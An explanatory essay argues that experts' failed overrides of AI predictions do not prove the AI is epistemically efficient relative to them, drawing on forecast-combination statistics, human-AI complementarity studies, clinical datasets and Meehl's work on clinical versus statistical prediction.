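# Why failed expert overrides need not mean an AI system is epistemically efficient

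## What epistemic efficiency means and why failed overrides seem to show it

In AI safety research, an AI system is called epistemically efficient relative to a person, in a given domain, if that person cannot predict its errors in advance. The idea is relevant to any workplace where professionals see an AI's prediction and can depart from it, as many doctors, judges and sales planners can. Such a departure is called an override. Overrides fail when, taken together, they make predictions less accurate than the AI's output alone.

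An estate agent's firm buys a model that predicts whether a house will sell within three months (the figures here are invented). Over 1,000 houses, the model alone would predict 850 correctly. The agent sees each prediction and overrides 100 of them. She is right on 40 of those houses and the model on 60, so the firm ends the year with 830 correct predictions instead of 850. It would have done better to leave the model alone. The 20 lost predictions are not enough evidence that the agent has nothing to add to the model, or in other words that the model is epistemically efficient relative to her, although they may seem to show this.

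### The definition and the market analogy

The term "epistemic efficiency" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI. His entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". An efficient agent can still be wrong, often and by a lot. In Yudkowsky's example, even a superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you shouldn't expect to know beforehand that its guess will be 10% too high. Any reasoning that led you to expect the overestimate would also be available to the superintelligence, which would correct its own guess.

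In symbols, let Y be the true value, A the AI's estimate, and I everything the person knows, including A. The AI is efficient relative to her if

E[Y − A | I] = 0

across the domain: given all she knows, the error she should expect is zero.

Yudkowsky mainly compares an efficient AI to the prices of heavily traded shares. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) defined an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information. Prices in such a market can be badly wrong and can correct sharply, but nobody can reliably predict the direction of the correction. Yudkowsky assumes that anyone who claims they can repeatedly predict 10% moves over a month in the shares of large American companies is mistaken. If an uncle boasts that he foresaw a move in General Motors shares, a sensible listener assumes he was lucky. Anyone who proposes to correct an efficient AI would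 deserve at least as much scepticism, and would bear the burden of proof. Failed overrides seem to justify that scepticism, as a poor trading record would justify doubting the uncle.

The presumption about share prices, however, rests on a mechanism. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that traders who find a sign that a share will be worth more buy it, which pushes the price up until it contains the news. A hospital's risk score has no such mechanism. A nurse who notices that the score runs high for some group of patients cannot profit in a way that also moves the score, so the error stays until someone retrains the model. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about companies, which he does not regard as efficient. A firm can persist for years in a mistake that many investors recognise, because they cannot make money by correcting it. In this respect,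 an AI's output is more like a company's decisions than its share price. It may still be efficient if the system has learned enough, but showing this requires evidence about that system in that domain.

Failed overrides are also weaker evidence of ignorance than a failure to beat the market. Suppose a trader expects a share to rise by 50% when its real prospects justify 5%. If she buys, she makes money on average, because she is right that the share is underpriced, even though she overestimates by how much. A forecaster who exaggerates to the same degree, raising an AI's estimate by 50% when it needed 5%, makes the forecast far worse. So when a trader fails to beat the market over many years, that is fairly good evidence that she has no information the price doesn't already reflect, whereas a forecaster's overrides can fail through exaggeration alone.

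### Efficient relative to whom

The "you" in Yudkowsky's definition can be an individual expert, an institution or all of humanity. The expert is taken as she actually works, with her habits, her off days and her own way of weighing the AI's view against hers. The institution has her reports, the AI's outputs and a record of what happened, and can look for patterns across thousands of cases. Humanity with all its tools sets the most demanding standard, and Yudkowsky says that an agent efficient relative to all of humanity, in every domain, is almost surely superintelligent. An AI that is efficient relative to humanity is also efficient relative to the institution and the expert, but it can be efficient relative to the expert without being efficient relative to the other two.

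An override study measures the answers that experts give after seeing the AI's, so it tests the AI only against the expert as she works, not against the other two comparators. In the estate agent's record, the model was wrong about 110 of the 900 houses where she agreed with it, or 12%, and about 40 of the 100 where she objected. Unless the model had already marked those 100 houses as doubtful, her objections predict its errors. She still should not have reversed its predictions, because it was right about those houses more often than she was. But her firm could quote sellers a lower probability for the houses she objects to, or send a colleague for a second look. With numerical forecasts, overrides can do even worse and still be informative. An expert who corrects in the right direction but by more than twice the amount needed makes the forecast worse every time, even though each correction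 points to a real error.

Failed overrides need not show that a model is efficient even relative to the expert as she actually works, because override studies usually report an average. Her overrides can make estimates worse on average while she still reliably improves on the model in a recognisable class of cases, perhaps houses on one street.

The institution in this comparison is an organisation that does the calculation its records allow, though perhaps few real organisations do this. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* holds that companies are not epistemically efficient relative to humans, with a possible exception for the very few that run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes, with enough participation and money behind them.

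### A fact the AI never had

The estate agent has walked through the houses and smelled damp in one of them. The model has only the floor area, the photographs and the street's past sales. If it predicts a quick sale for that house and she expects a long wait, she can predict its error, so strictly by the definition the model is not efficient relative to her. But its prediction may have been the best possible from the data it had, and it seems harsh to call the model inefficient when it only lacked information.

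Let J be the AI's own information, and suppose the AI makes perfect use of it, so that A = E[Y | J]. The AI's error then has an expected value of zero given J. If a person knows A but nothing outside J, the law of iterated expectations implies that the expected error is also zero given what she knows, so she finds no bias to correct. This result isn't guaranteed for a person who knows something outside J. Perfect reasoning therefore guarantees efficiency only relative to people who know no more than the AI does. Yudkowsky's argument about the hydrogen atoms works because the human in it contributes only a line of thought, which the machine can reproduce. The argument doesn't extend to a human who contributes an observation the machine lacks, such as a smell in a hallway.

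Economists met the same problem and dealt with it by grading efficiency according to the information involved. Weak-form tests, in Fama's survey, ask whether prices already reflect the history of past prices. Semi-strong tests ask about public information generally, such as earnings announcements. Strong-form tests ask whether anyone has exclusive access to something that prices leave out. The grades carry over to AI quite naturally:

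| Form | What the critic of the AI may use | The estate agent's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | The AI's past predictions and how they turned out | The model has run high every winter |
| Semi-strong | Everything in the file that both the AI and the expert can read | The photographs show a cracked wall and the model ignores it |
| Strong | Private facts as well | The damp |

Fama concluded that the evidence from share prices largely supported the weak and semi-strong forms of market efficiency. The strong form had known exceptions. Specialists on the New York Stock Exchange, who could see other people's unfilled orders, apparently profited from them, and company officers sometimes had information about their firms that share prices didn't reflect. These exceptions are evidence against the strong form, but they don't show that share prices reflect public earnings reports badly. Similarly,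 if a doctor beats an AI because the patient told her something in the corridor, her success shows that the AI lacked contextual information (facts about a case that the expert has and the AI never received), but it doesn't show that the AI misread the chart.

Professional skill and access to information do not guarantee an edge, either. Fama reports Michael Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds between 1955 and 1964. After all charges, investors ended the decade about 15% behind a simple portfolio of the same risk. With all expenses added back, including estimated brokerage, the funds matched that portfolio. Their well-equipped, full-time analysts had shown no sign of special information. Fama cautioned that a fund that did beat the norm might have had keener insight into public facts or exclusive access to private ones, and that nobody could tell which from the returns alone. The same caution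 applies to experts and AI, but with an AI someone can check directly by typing the missing fact into the system and seeing whether the expert's judgement still helps.

### Whether the threshold matters

In a comment on the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wrote that he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency. He argued that being efficient relative to someone roughly means being smarter than that person in every way, whereas the systems people worry about are usually smarter in only some ways. In his view, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when humans lose their last advantage. He did consider that threshold fundamental to the question of how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

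Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and has precedents in market prices and superhuman game-playing. It also gives a short answer to people who predict that a powerful AI will believe something foolish when a human can already see the better inference. He conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

Christiano seems to have the better argument about the danger of AI systems, since a machine with exploitable blind spots can still do enormous harm. But override studies concern exactly the case he makes an exception for. A hospital deciding whether its radiologists should keep reviewing an AI's readings needs to know whether they can still improve those readings, so even their last remaining advantage over the AI matters.

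### How often overrides fail

Overrides often fail in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems are old. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The paper looked for complementarity, a combination more accurate than either party alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) writes the condition as L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}, where L is the measured error, and points out that nobody can check it until the outcomes are known.

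On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), though they did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). When the AI was the stronger party, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 standard deviations, but when people were stronger, the combination beat both by 0.46.

The shortfall of 0.54 largely measures failed overrides, although Vaccaro and colleagues do not use the term. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. A participant who always accepted the AI's answer would match the AI's score, so if a participant scores lower, the difference must come from cases where she departed from the AI's answer.

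One experiment in the collection used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This hypothesis is about how people choose between answers and doesn't settle what the hotel-review readers knew. They were crowdworkers with no special access to the hotels, so they may well have had very little to contribute. The meta-analysis covers doctors, students and crowdworkers, and its results vary greatly between experiments.

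Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and asked whether participants had had any chance to learn. Mostly they had not. The typical study ran for a single session of about 30 trials, without practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions with outcome feedback. When the reanalysis separated those out, the estimates moved:

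| Conditions in Berger and colleagues | Effect sizes | Gain or loss against the better party (g) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Both intervals for feedback include zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the paper calls for experiments before anyone draws causal conclusions. The result also may not show that people know something the AI doesn't. In three studies with trial-by-trial data, participants learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Learning to defer brings the combined score up towards the AI's own, but cannot take it higher. Only a reliable gain over the AI would show that people had something to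 add. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when a statistical procedure combines independent human and AI judgements, though this is the position of an institution rather than a lone expert.

### How people misuse advice

If experts can hold useful information and still do damage, they must be handling the AI's advice badly. Psychologists call it automation bias when people give the AI's output too much weight relative to their own information, and automation neglect when they give it too little. According to *User Friendly and Adaptable Discriminative AI* (2023), automation bias can arise when people rely on rules of thumb, regard the machine as superior, or make less effort because they are sharing the work.

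One cause of automation neglect is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this in five experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school and forecast how well real past students had done. Some first saw the results of their own practice forecasts for 15 applicants, some saw a statistical model's results, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay over the next ten applicants. Across the experiments that used this task, the model's forecasts correlated 0.53 with the outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it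 outperform them. The pattern was the same in a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers, where the human forecasters made nearly twice the model's error. Seeing the model err reduced confidence in the model every time, while seeing a human make larger errors reduced confidence in the human in only one experiment of four.

These participants saw the same variables that went into the model and had no other information about the cases. The experiments show that people will turn down a better forecaster for poor reasons, but they provide little evidence about what an experienced professional might know. Participants also faced an all-or-nothing choice, whereas an override is a decision about one case. Expertise does not seem to remove the aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with more knowledge of the domain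 relied less on a formula and did worse, and *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites later work that also found stronger aversion among experts.

A person can also trust the AI the right amount overall but on the wrong questions. This is miscalibrated deference, where the choice to follow or override the AI doesn't match when it is right. Suppose an AI gets one in five yes-or-no questions wrong. A user who overrides one answer in five has about the right level of suspicion, but if she picks which answers to override at random, accuracy drops from 80% to 68%, because most of the answers she reverses were correct.

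Some overrides have little to do with judgement of the case. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which workers forecast an outcome using private information and an algorithm's signal. Their choice to follow or override the algorithm reveals something about their ability. Less skilled workers would forecast better by following it, but they sometimes rationally override it to protect their reputations. A researcher who counted those overrides would learn something about the workers' career worries, but little about whether anyone could have foreseen the algorithm's errors.

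## How a useful judgement can still make the answer worse

When a forecast is a number, a few lines of algebra give the exact point at which an expert's adjustments start to do harm. Let e be the AI's error, meaning the truth minus the AI's forecast, and let d be the adjustment the expert wants to make. If a model predicts that a house will sell in 60 days and the estate agent expects 80, then d is 20. If the house sells in 70 days, e is 10. Her firm doesn't have to choose between 60 and 80. It can apply any fraction k of her adjustment, which leaves an error of e − kd. With E standing for the average over many houses, the mean squared error then changes by

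−2kE(ed) + k²E(d²).

The term with E(ed) is the benefit of moving in the right direction, and it grows in proportion to k. The term with E(d²) is the cost of moving at all, and it grows with the square of k. So a small enough dose of a useful adjustment always helps, even when the full dose does harm. The best fraction is

k* = E(ed) / E(d²).

An ordinary override applies the whole adjustment, which changes the mean squared error by (1 − 2k*)E(d²), so it makes the forecast worse whenever k* is below 1/2. The AI is efficient relative to this expert only if she can't predict its errors from anything she knows. Her adjustments then can't predict them either, so E(ed) and k* must both be zero, which is a much stronger condition than k* being below 1/2. If k* is between 0 and 1/2, overriding the forecast makes it worse, but applying a fraction k* of her adjustment would improve it.

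Suppose the model's errors and the agent's adjustments both average zero and both have a typical size (the root of the mean square) of 20 days, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. Then k* is 0.4:

| Fraction of her adjustment applied | Mean squared error | Typical error in days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the model alone) | 400 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 352 | 18.8 |
| 0.4 | 336 | 18.3 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 20.0 |
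| 1 (a full override) | 480 | 21.9 |

A fixed procedure such as "apply 40% of her adjustment" is a combination rule. The expert's residual value is the reduction in error under the best possible rule, here 64 out of 400 if no better rule exists. Companies that keep both their original and adjusted sales forecasts can estimate k* from these records, though planners may start to inflate their adjustments if they learn that someone is discounting them.

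The size of k* doesn't measure how much the expert knows. An agent who always knew the model's exact error but proposed three times the right correction would have a k* of 1/3. Her overrides would double the size of every error, but applying a third of each adjustment would remove the error completely. Another agent with the same k* but a typical adjustment of only two days could reduce the mean squared error by about 0.1% at most. To tell the two agents apart, the firm needs the correlation between e and d. When both average zero, the square of that correlation is the share of the model's mean squared error that the best scaling removes.

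### Testing whether k* is zero

A k* of zero is necessary for efficiency but not sufficient, because a non-linear rule might still help. Suppose the agent objects mainly to unusual houses, which sell slowly. Whenever she objects, the sale takes six days longer than the model predicted. If she raises the estimate by ten days as often as she lowers it by ten, E(ed) is zero and her adjustments look worthless. But the firm could improve its forecasts by adding six days whenever she objects, whichever direction she chooses.

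A positive k* can mislead too. If the model's estimates are five days too low for every house and the agent always raises them, k* will be positive even if she picks the size of each increase at random. The firm could fix that error by adding five days to every estimate, so it should remove constant biases before giving her any credit.

When k* is zero, economic forecasters say that the AI's forecast encompasses the expert's. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, describe one forecast as encompassing another if it should receive all the weight in the best weighted average of the two. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) explains that such tests regress one forecast's error on the difference between the two errors. If the AI's error is the one regressed, that difference is the expert's forecast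 minus the AI's, or d, and the coefficient is k*. For yes-or-no outcomes, *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses a probit regression, which relates the chance of a recession to the log-odds from two competing forecasts, and checks whether one of them still matters given the other. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) defines a general form of encompassing that also covers non-linear rules. A test of this kind would detect the case of the agent with the odd houses if it included the right rule.

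Sometimes one forecast adds nothing to another. *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (2018) compared forecasts from DSGE models, a standard kind of model of a whole economy, with forecasts based only on past values, and found that the latter contained no information that the DSGE forecasts lacked. The paper also points out that a forecast with a larger typical error may still contain useful independent information, so an expert who is less accurate than the AI isn't necessarily redundant.

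The firm must test k* on new cases. A fraction chosen to fit past records can't raise the error on those records, so even a worthless expert will appear to help a little. With 50 past cases, the apparent gain from such an expert is on average about 2% of the AI's mean squared error, and applying the estimated fraction to new cases would raise the error by about as much. Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, point out that estimating a parameter whose true value is zero adds noise to forecasts, and they adjust the comparison to allow for it. Without that adjustment, a test on new cases is slightly biased against the expert, so a small increase in error is only weak evidence that she knows nothing.

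### When the two forecasts share errors

The best weight for an expert depends on how accurate she is and also on whether she makes the same mistakes as the AI. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, derived the weights for two unbiased forecasts. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, restate the result. If σA and σH are the standard deviations of the AI's and the human's errors, and ρ is the correlation between them, the best weight on the human is

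w = (σA² − ρσAσH) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH).

This is k* again, with d as the gap between her forecast and the AI's. Take an AI with a standard deviation of 1 and a human with a standard deviation of 2, so that replacing the AI's forecast with hers would raise the error variance from 1 to 4:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the human | Variance at the best weight | Variance of a simple average |
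| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −1/3 | 0.8 | 2.05 |

Suppose the two forecasters' errors are independent, and the weaker forecaster's error variance is four times the AI's. Giving her forecast a fifth of the weight makes the combined variance a fifth lower than the AI's alone. A simple average gives her forecast too much weight and does worse than the AI alone, as it would whenever her variance is more than three times the AI's.

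At a correlation of 0.5, her forecast behaves like the AI's forecast with random noise added, and the best rule ignores it. At 0.8, her forecast becomes useful again, because whatever misleads the AI misleads her even more. If her forecast is above the AI's, both are probably too high. For example, if the AI predicts 60 days and she predicts 66, the best estimate is 58. On average, her overrides would point the wrong way, but anyone who knew about the pattern could use them to predict the AI's errors.

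Few organisations could safely use a negative weight, because it is so sensitive to its inputs. If the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the human's 1.1, raising the correlation between them from 0.90 to 0.95 moves the human's best weight from 0.04 to −0.38. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Using euro area economic forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, Radchenko and colleagues found that allowing even slightly negative weights could bring improvements of more than 10%, so the information in shared errors has some practical use.

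Positive weights are also hard to estimate. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that the Bates–Granger weights perform poorly in practice, and that simple combinations have repeatedly beaten sophisticated ones. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that the estimates vary so much that they are often further from the true optimum than equal weights are. An office with a strong AI, a weaker expert and a few dozen past cases would make its forecasts worse by using equal weights, but its estimated weight would be unreliable. The expert could therefore have residual value that nobody there can extract. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of this work, the usual theory also assumes that each forecaster's error variance stays the same over time. An update to the AI can suddenly make that assumption false.

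### Yes-or-no answers

The firm can't apply 40% of an adjustment to a yes-or-no prediction, but it can decide case by case whether to follow the human's override or keep the AI's answer. Researchers call this routing.

Of the estate agent's 100 overrides, 40 were right and 60 were wrong, which left her firm with 20 fewer correct predictions than the model alone. Suppose she had marked 30 of them as confident, and 24 of those were right. If the firm had followed only the confident ones, it would have gained 24 correct predictions and lost 6, finishing the year with 868 compared with the model's 850. The whole loss came from the 70 hesitant overrides, of which 16 were right.

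The firm needs to recognise good overrides before it knows the outcomes. If each override has a 40% chance of being right, any five have about a 1% chance of all being right, so a firm that searches her record street by street afterwards may well find one where she was right every time. Her confidence is a better way to identify good overrides because she can state it when she makes them, but the firm should still test any rule based on confidence on next year's houses.

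Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a theorem about yes-or-no questions. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person working alone, and any answer they agree on stands. Then the combination beats both of them if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. This is because the final answers differ from the AI's only where the person overrode it, so each right override adds one correct answer and each wrong one removes one. A combination that beats the AI also beats the person, who is less accurate than the AI.

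The paper applied this framework to seven clinical datasets. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The overrides counted here are the cases in which they kept their own diagnosis against the AI's:

| Dataset in Campagner and colleagues | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 202 | 238 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
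| Heart traces (ECG) | 71 | 102 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 410 | 649 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 336 | 350 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 45 | 9 | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 494 | 345 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 954 | 251 | 77% | 73% | 80% |

In the top four datasets, the AI outperformed the doctors, most overrides were wrong, and the final answers were worse than the AI's. The combination did best only where the doctors alone had outperformed the AI, which is similar to the pattern in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

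In the knee MRI study, the 12 radiologists lost 36 correct answers by overriding the AI and another 10 by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed. But their objections were informative. The AI was right 92% of the time when a radiologist's first diagnosis matched its own, but only 54% of the time when a radiologist overrode it. So the overrides, like the estate agent's, were a useful sign of which scans deserved a second look, even though reversing the AI's answer on all of them would make the results worse. A real AI's probabilities might have identified the same scans. The researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven studies, including this one, so the pattern of its errors partly reflects how they set it up.

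Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. Their counts don't fit this explanation very well, because doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements in those four datasets, compared with 47% to 73% in the other three. If anything, they corrected the AI too often. The tasks and doctors differed between studies, but a simpler explanation for the failures is that a more accurate AI makes fewer errors, so a doctor who objects just as readily will be wrong more often.

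The spinal X-ray study shows that the condition about agreed answers isn't essential. The doctors sometimes changed an answer they had shared with the AI, and more often than not this made the answer worse. They still gained nine points over their unaided accuracy, because their right overrides outnumbered their wrong ones five to one. Campagner and colleagues also prove a general version of the theorem, in which the net gain from resolving disagreements must exceed the net loss from abandoning agreed answers.

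### No rule is safe in advance

The rule of following only confident overrides worked because the agent happened to be more confident when she was more likely to be right and the model wrong. This isn't guaranteed even if both are calibrated, meaning that things they give a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered every fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. They proved that unless such a rule essentially always defers to the same party, it does worse than the least accurate party in some situation.

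A small invented example shows how this can happen. The agent and the model each give a probability that a house will sell within three months, and the firm follows whichever of them is more confident:

| Houses | Her probability | The model's probability | Houses that sold in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 80% | 97.5% | 39 |
| 10 | 80% | 35% | 1 |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 6 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. Of the 50 houses she gave an 80% chance of selling, 40 sold, and of the 20 the model gave 35%, 7 sold. On her own, she predicts a sale every time and gets 46 houses right, while the model gets 52. The firm's rule gets only 44, because it uses her prediction on the ten houses where she is confident but mostly wrong, and the model's on the ten where she is hesitant but mostly right.

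Her 80% was accurate as an average over 50 houses, but far too high for the ten where the model's answer differed from hers. Calibration is measured for each of them separately, but the success of a combination rule depends on how often each is right when their answers differ. If the firm had a record of past disagreements, it would learn to reverse its rule, following the model when she is confident and her when she is hesitant. That would get 54 houses right, two more than the model alone.

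The theorem has an exception for complete certainty. A calibrated expert who puts the probability at exactly 0 or 1 is always right, whatever information the AI has. An agent who has seen a demolition order taped to the front door can safely override any prediction of a sale, but 95% confidence wouldn't guarantee that an override is safe. Peng and colleagues use this exception to suggest that one party decide and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes.

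This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that averaging or following the more confident party usually fails. Peng and colleagues reviewed methods that succeed and found that these methods rely either on independent errors or on data about how the parties perform together. A firm can't count on its expert and its AI making independent errors, so it would need data on how the two perform together.

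A rule for combining human and AI judgements may not need much data. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) describes a method for combining people's labels for images with a classifier's probabilities. The method updates those probabilities using the person's label and a table of how often people mistake each category for another, such as a bear for a dog. On one set of images, people got 4.6% wrong and the classifier 6.1%, while the combination got 2.9% wrong. On a harder set, people got 10.0% wrong and the classifier 11.1%, while the combination got 6.6% wrong. Ten labelled images were enough to fit the rule effectively. The method assumes that people and the classifier err independently within each category, which was roughly true for these images. People labelled the images without seeing the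 classifier's answer, which probably helped to keep their errors separate.

Two weak signals can together be strong evidence if their errors are independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the probability is 83%. But if they detect the same cases and raise false alarms about the same patients, the probability stays at 6.5% after the second flag.

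### How much do people and AI err together?

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who knows how closely an AI's forecasts resemble her own but not how closely they track the truth. This is common. For example, a scientist can quickly get a language model to forecast the results of a thousand experiments, but she has to run the experiments to find out which forecasts were right. If she knew both, she could benefit from any AI forecast that wasn't completely redundant. Otherwise, she can still be sure of a gain if she believes that the AI is at least somewhat informative and that its errors are negatively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, she can be sure of a gain only if the AI is good enough, and her own forecasts noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. The same algebra applies with the roles reversed,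 when a firm knows its AI well but is unsure about its expert.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI has since superseded. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 survey experiments in social science. The researchers also tried prompts that asked the AI to correct likely human errors or to argue against the obvious answer, but only one of 12 trials produced a negative correlation. In that trial, on the survey experiments, a cautious rule for combining the human and AI forecasts reduced the mean squared error by about 6% compared with the best forecast based on the human answers alone.

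The figure of 0.96 may exaggerate how much the knowledge of people and language models overlaps. The raw human forecasts on ForecastBench had a mean squared error of 0.514, and the best forecast based on the same human answers had 0.154. Recalibration could therefore remove about 70% of the human error without any help from an AI. If the AI's forecasts were miscalibrated in a similar way, the two sets of errors would be highly correlated even if people and the AI knew quite different things about each question. Still, the cautious rule gained almost nothing on ForecastBench, so these results give no sign of a large untapped benefit.

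Overlap between people's errors matters too. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compares a majority vote among people with a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements between a first person and a machine. If the people tend to make the same mistakes as each other but different ones from the machine, the procedure can beat the majority vote even when the machine is less accurate than the people. That advantage disappears when people's errors resemble the machine's more than one another's.

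Amin and colleagues attribute the overlap to shared evidence. In their model, the human and the AI each see some of a common pool of equally informative clues and form an estimate from them. The human then combines the two estimates as though they were independent, although some clues went into both. This error is signal dependence neglect, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Researchers have found radiologists double-counting evidence in a similar way.

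Suppose the expert has 10 clues and the AI has 20, including 8 of hers. If the uncertainty before anyone sees a clue has a variance of 1, and each clue carries a tenth as much information as that starting point, the model's formulas give the AI alone a mean squared error of 0.333. If the expert sees the AI's estimate but counts the shared clues twice, her error is 0.350, so her override fails even though she has two clues that the AI lacks. If she allowed for the overlap, her error would be 0.327. She could have reduced the AI's error by only about 2%, and counting the shared clues twice adds more error than that.

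Amin and colleagues divide the effect of giving someone an AI's advice into the value of the new information and a penalty for misusing it. The same division applies when an expert overrides an AI. Overrides fail when the penalty for misuse is larger than the expert's residual value. For the estate agent whose k* was 0.4, the residual value was 64 and the penalty was 144, so her full overrides added 80 to the mean squared error.

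In this model, a sufficiently capable AI will always do better alone if people keep double-counting shared evidence, but never if they combine the estimates perfectly. The paper concludes that the case for full automation comes entirely from misuse. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the expert always has at least one clue the AI lacks. As the AI takes in more of the evidence available to it, the value she adds shrinks towards the value of the clues it can't reach, such as the smell of damp in a hallway. If the AI has all of her clues, the formula gives her added value as zero.

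## Clinicians against formulas: good observers who combined badly

Psychologists were arguing about overrides long before modern AI. They wanted to know whether a trained person who reads a file and forms an impression (clinical prediction) does better than a fixed formula that turns a few facts from the file into a number (statistical prediction). Paul Meehl, an American psychologist and practising therapist, collected the evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Research since then has mostly favoured the formula, but it has also found clinicians who drew unhelpful conclusions from useful observations.

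### The case for the formula

Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one defines relevance. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better, as the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies were about predicting success in education or training, return to crime, or recovery from serious mental illness, and that he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

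In one of these studies, counsellors at the University of Minnesota forecast the first-term grades of 162 new students. They had test scores, personality and interest questionnaires and an interview with each student. A clerk put two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The clerk's forecasts correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors. The differences were not statistically significant, but the extra information gave the counsellors no visible advantage.

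Another study in the book included an early test of overrides. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. A two-variable equation was more accurate than 11 of them, and the other three beat it by margins that could have been due to chance. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction, their forecasts still tended to be less accurate than the equation's, although this result was only borderline significant. The counsellors also generally overestimated grades, which a college could have corrected by subtracting a constant from their forecasts.

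Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They describe a study in which clinicians used intelligence test results to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A formula correctly diagnosed about 83% of new cases, compared with about 63% for inexperienced clinicians and 58% for experienced ones. After seeing the formula's conclusions, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%, but both groups remained less accurate than the formula.

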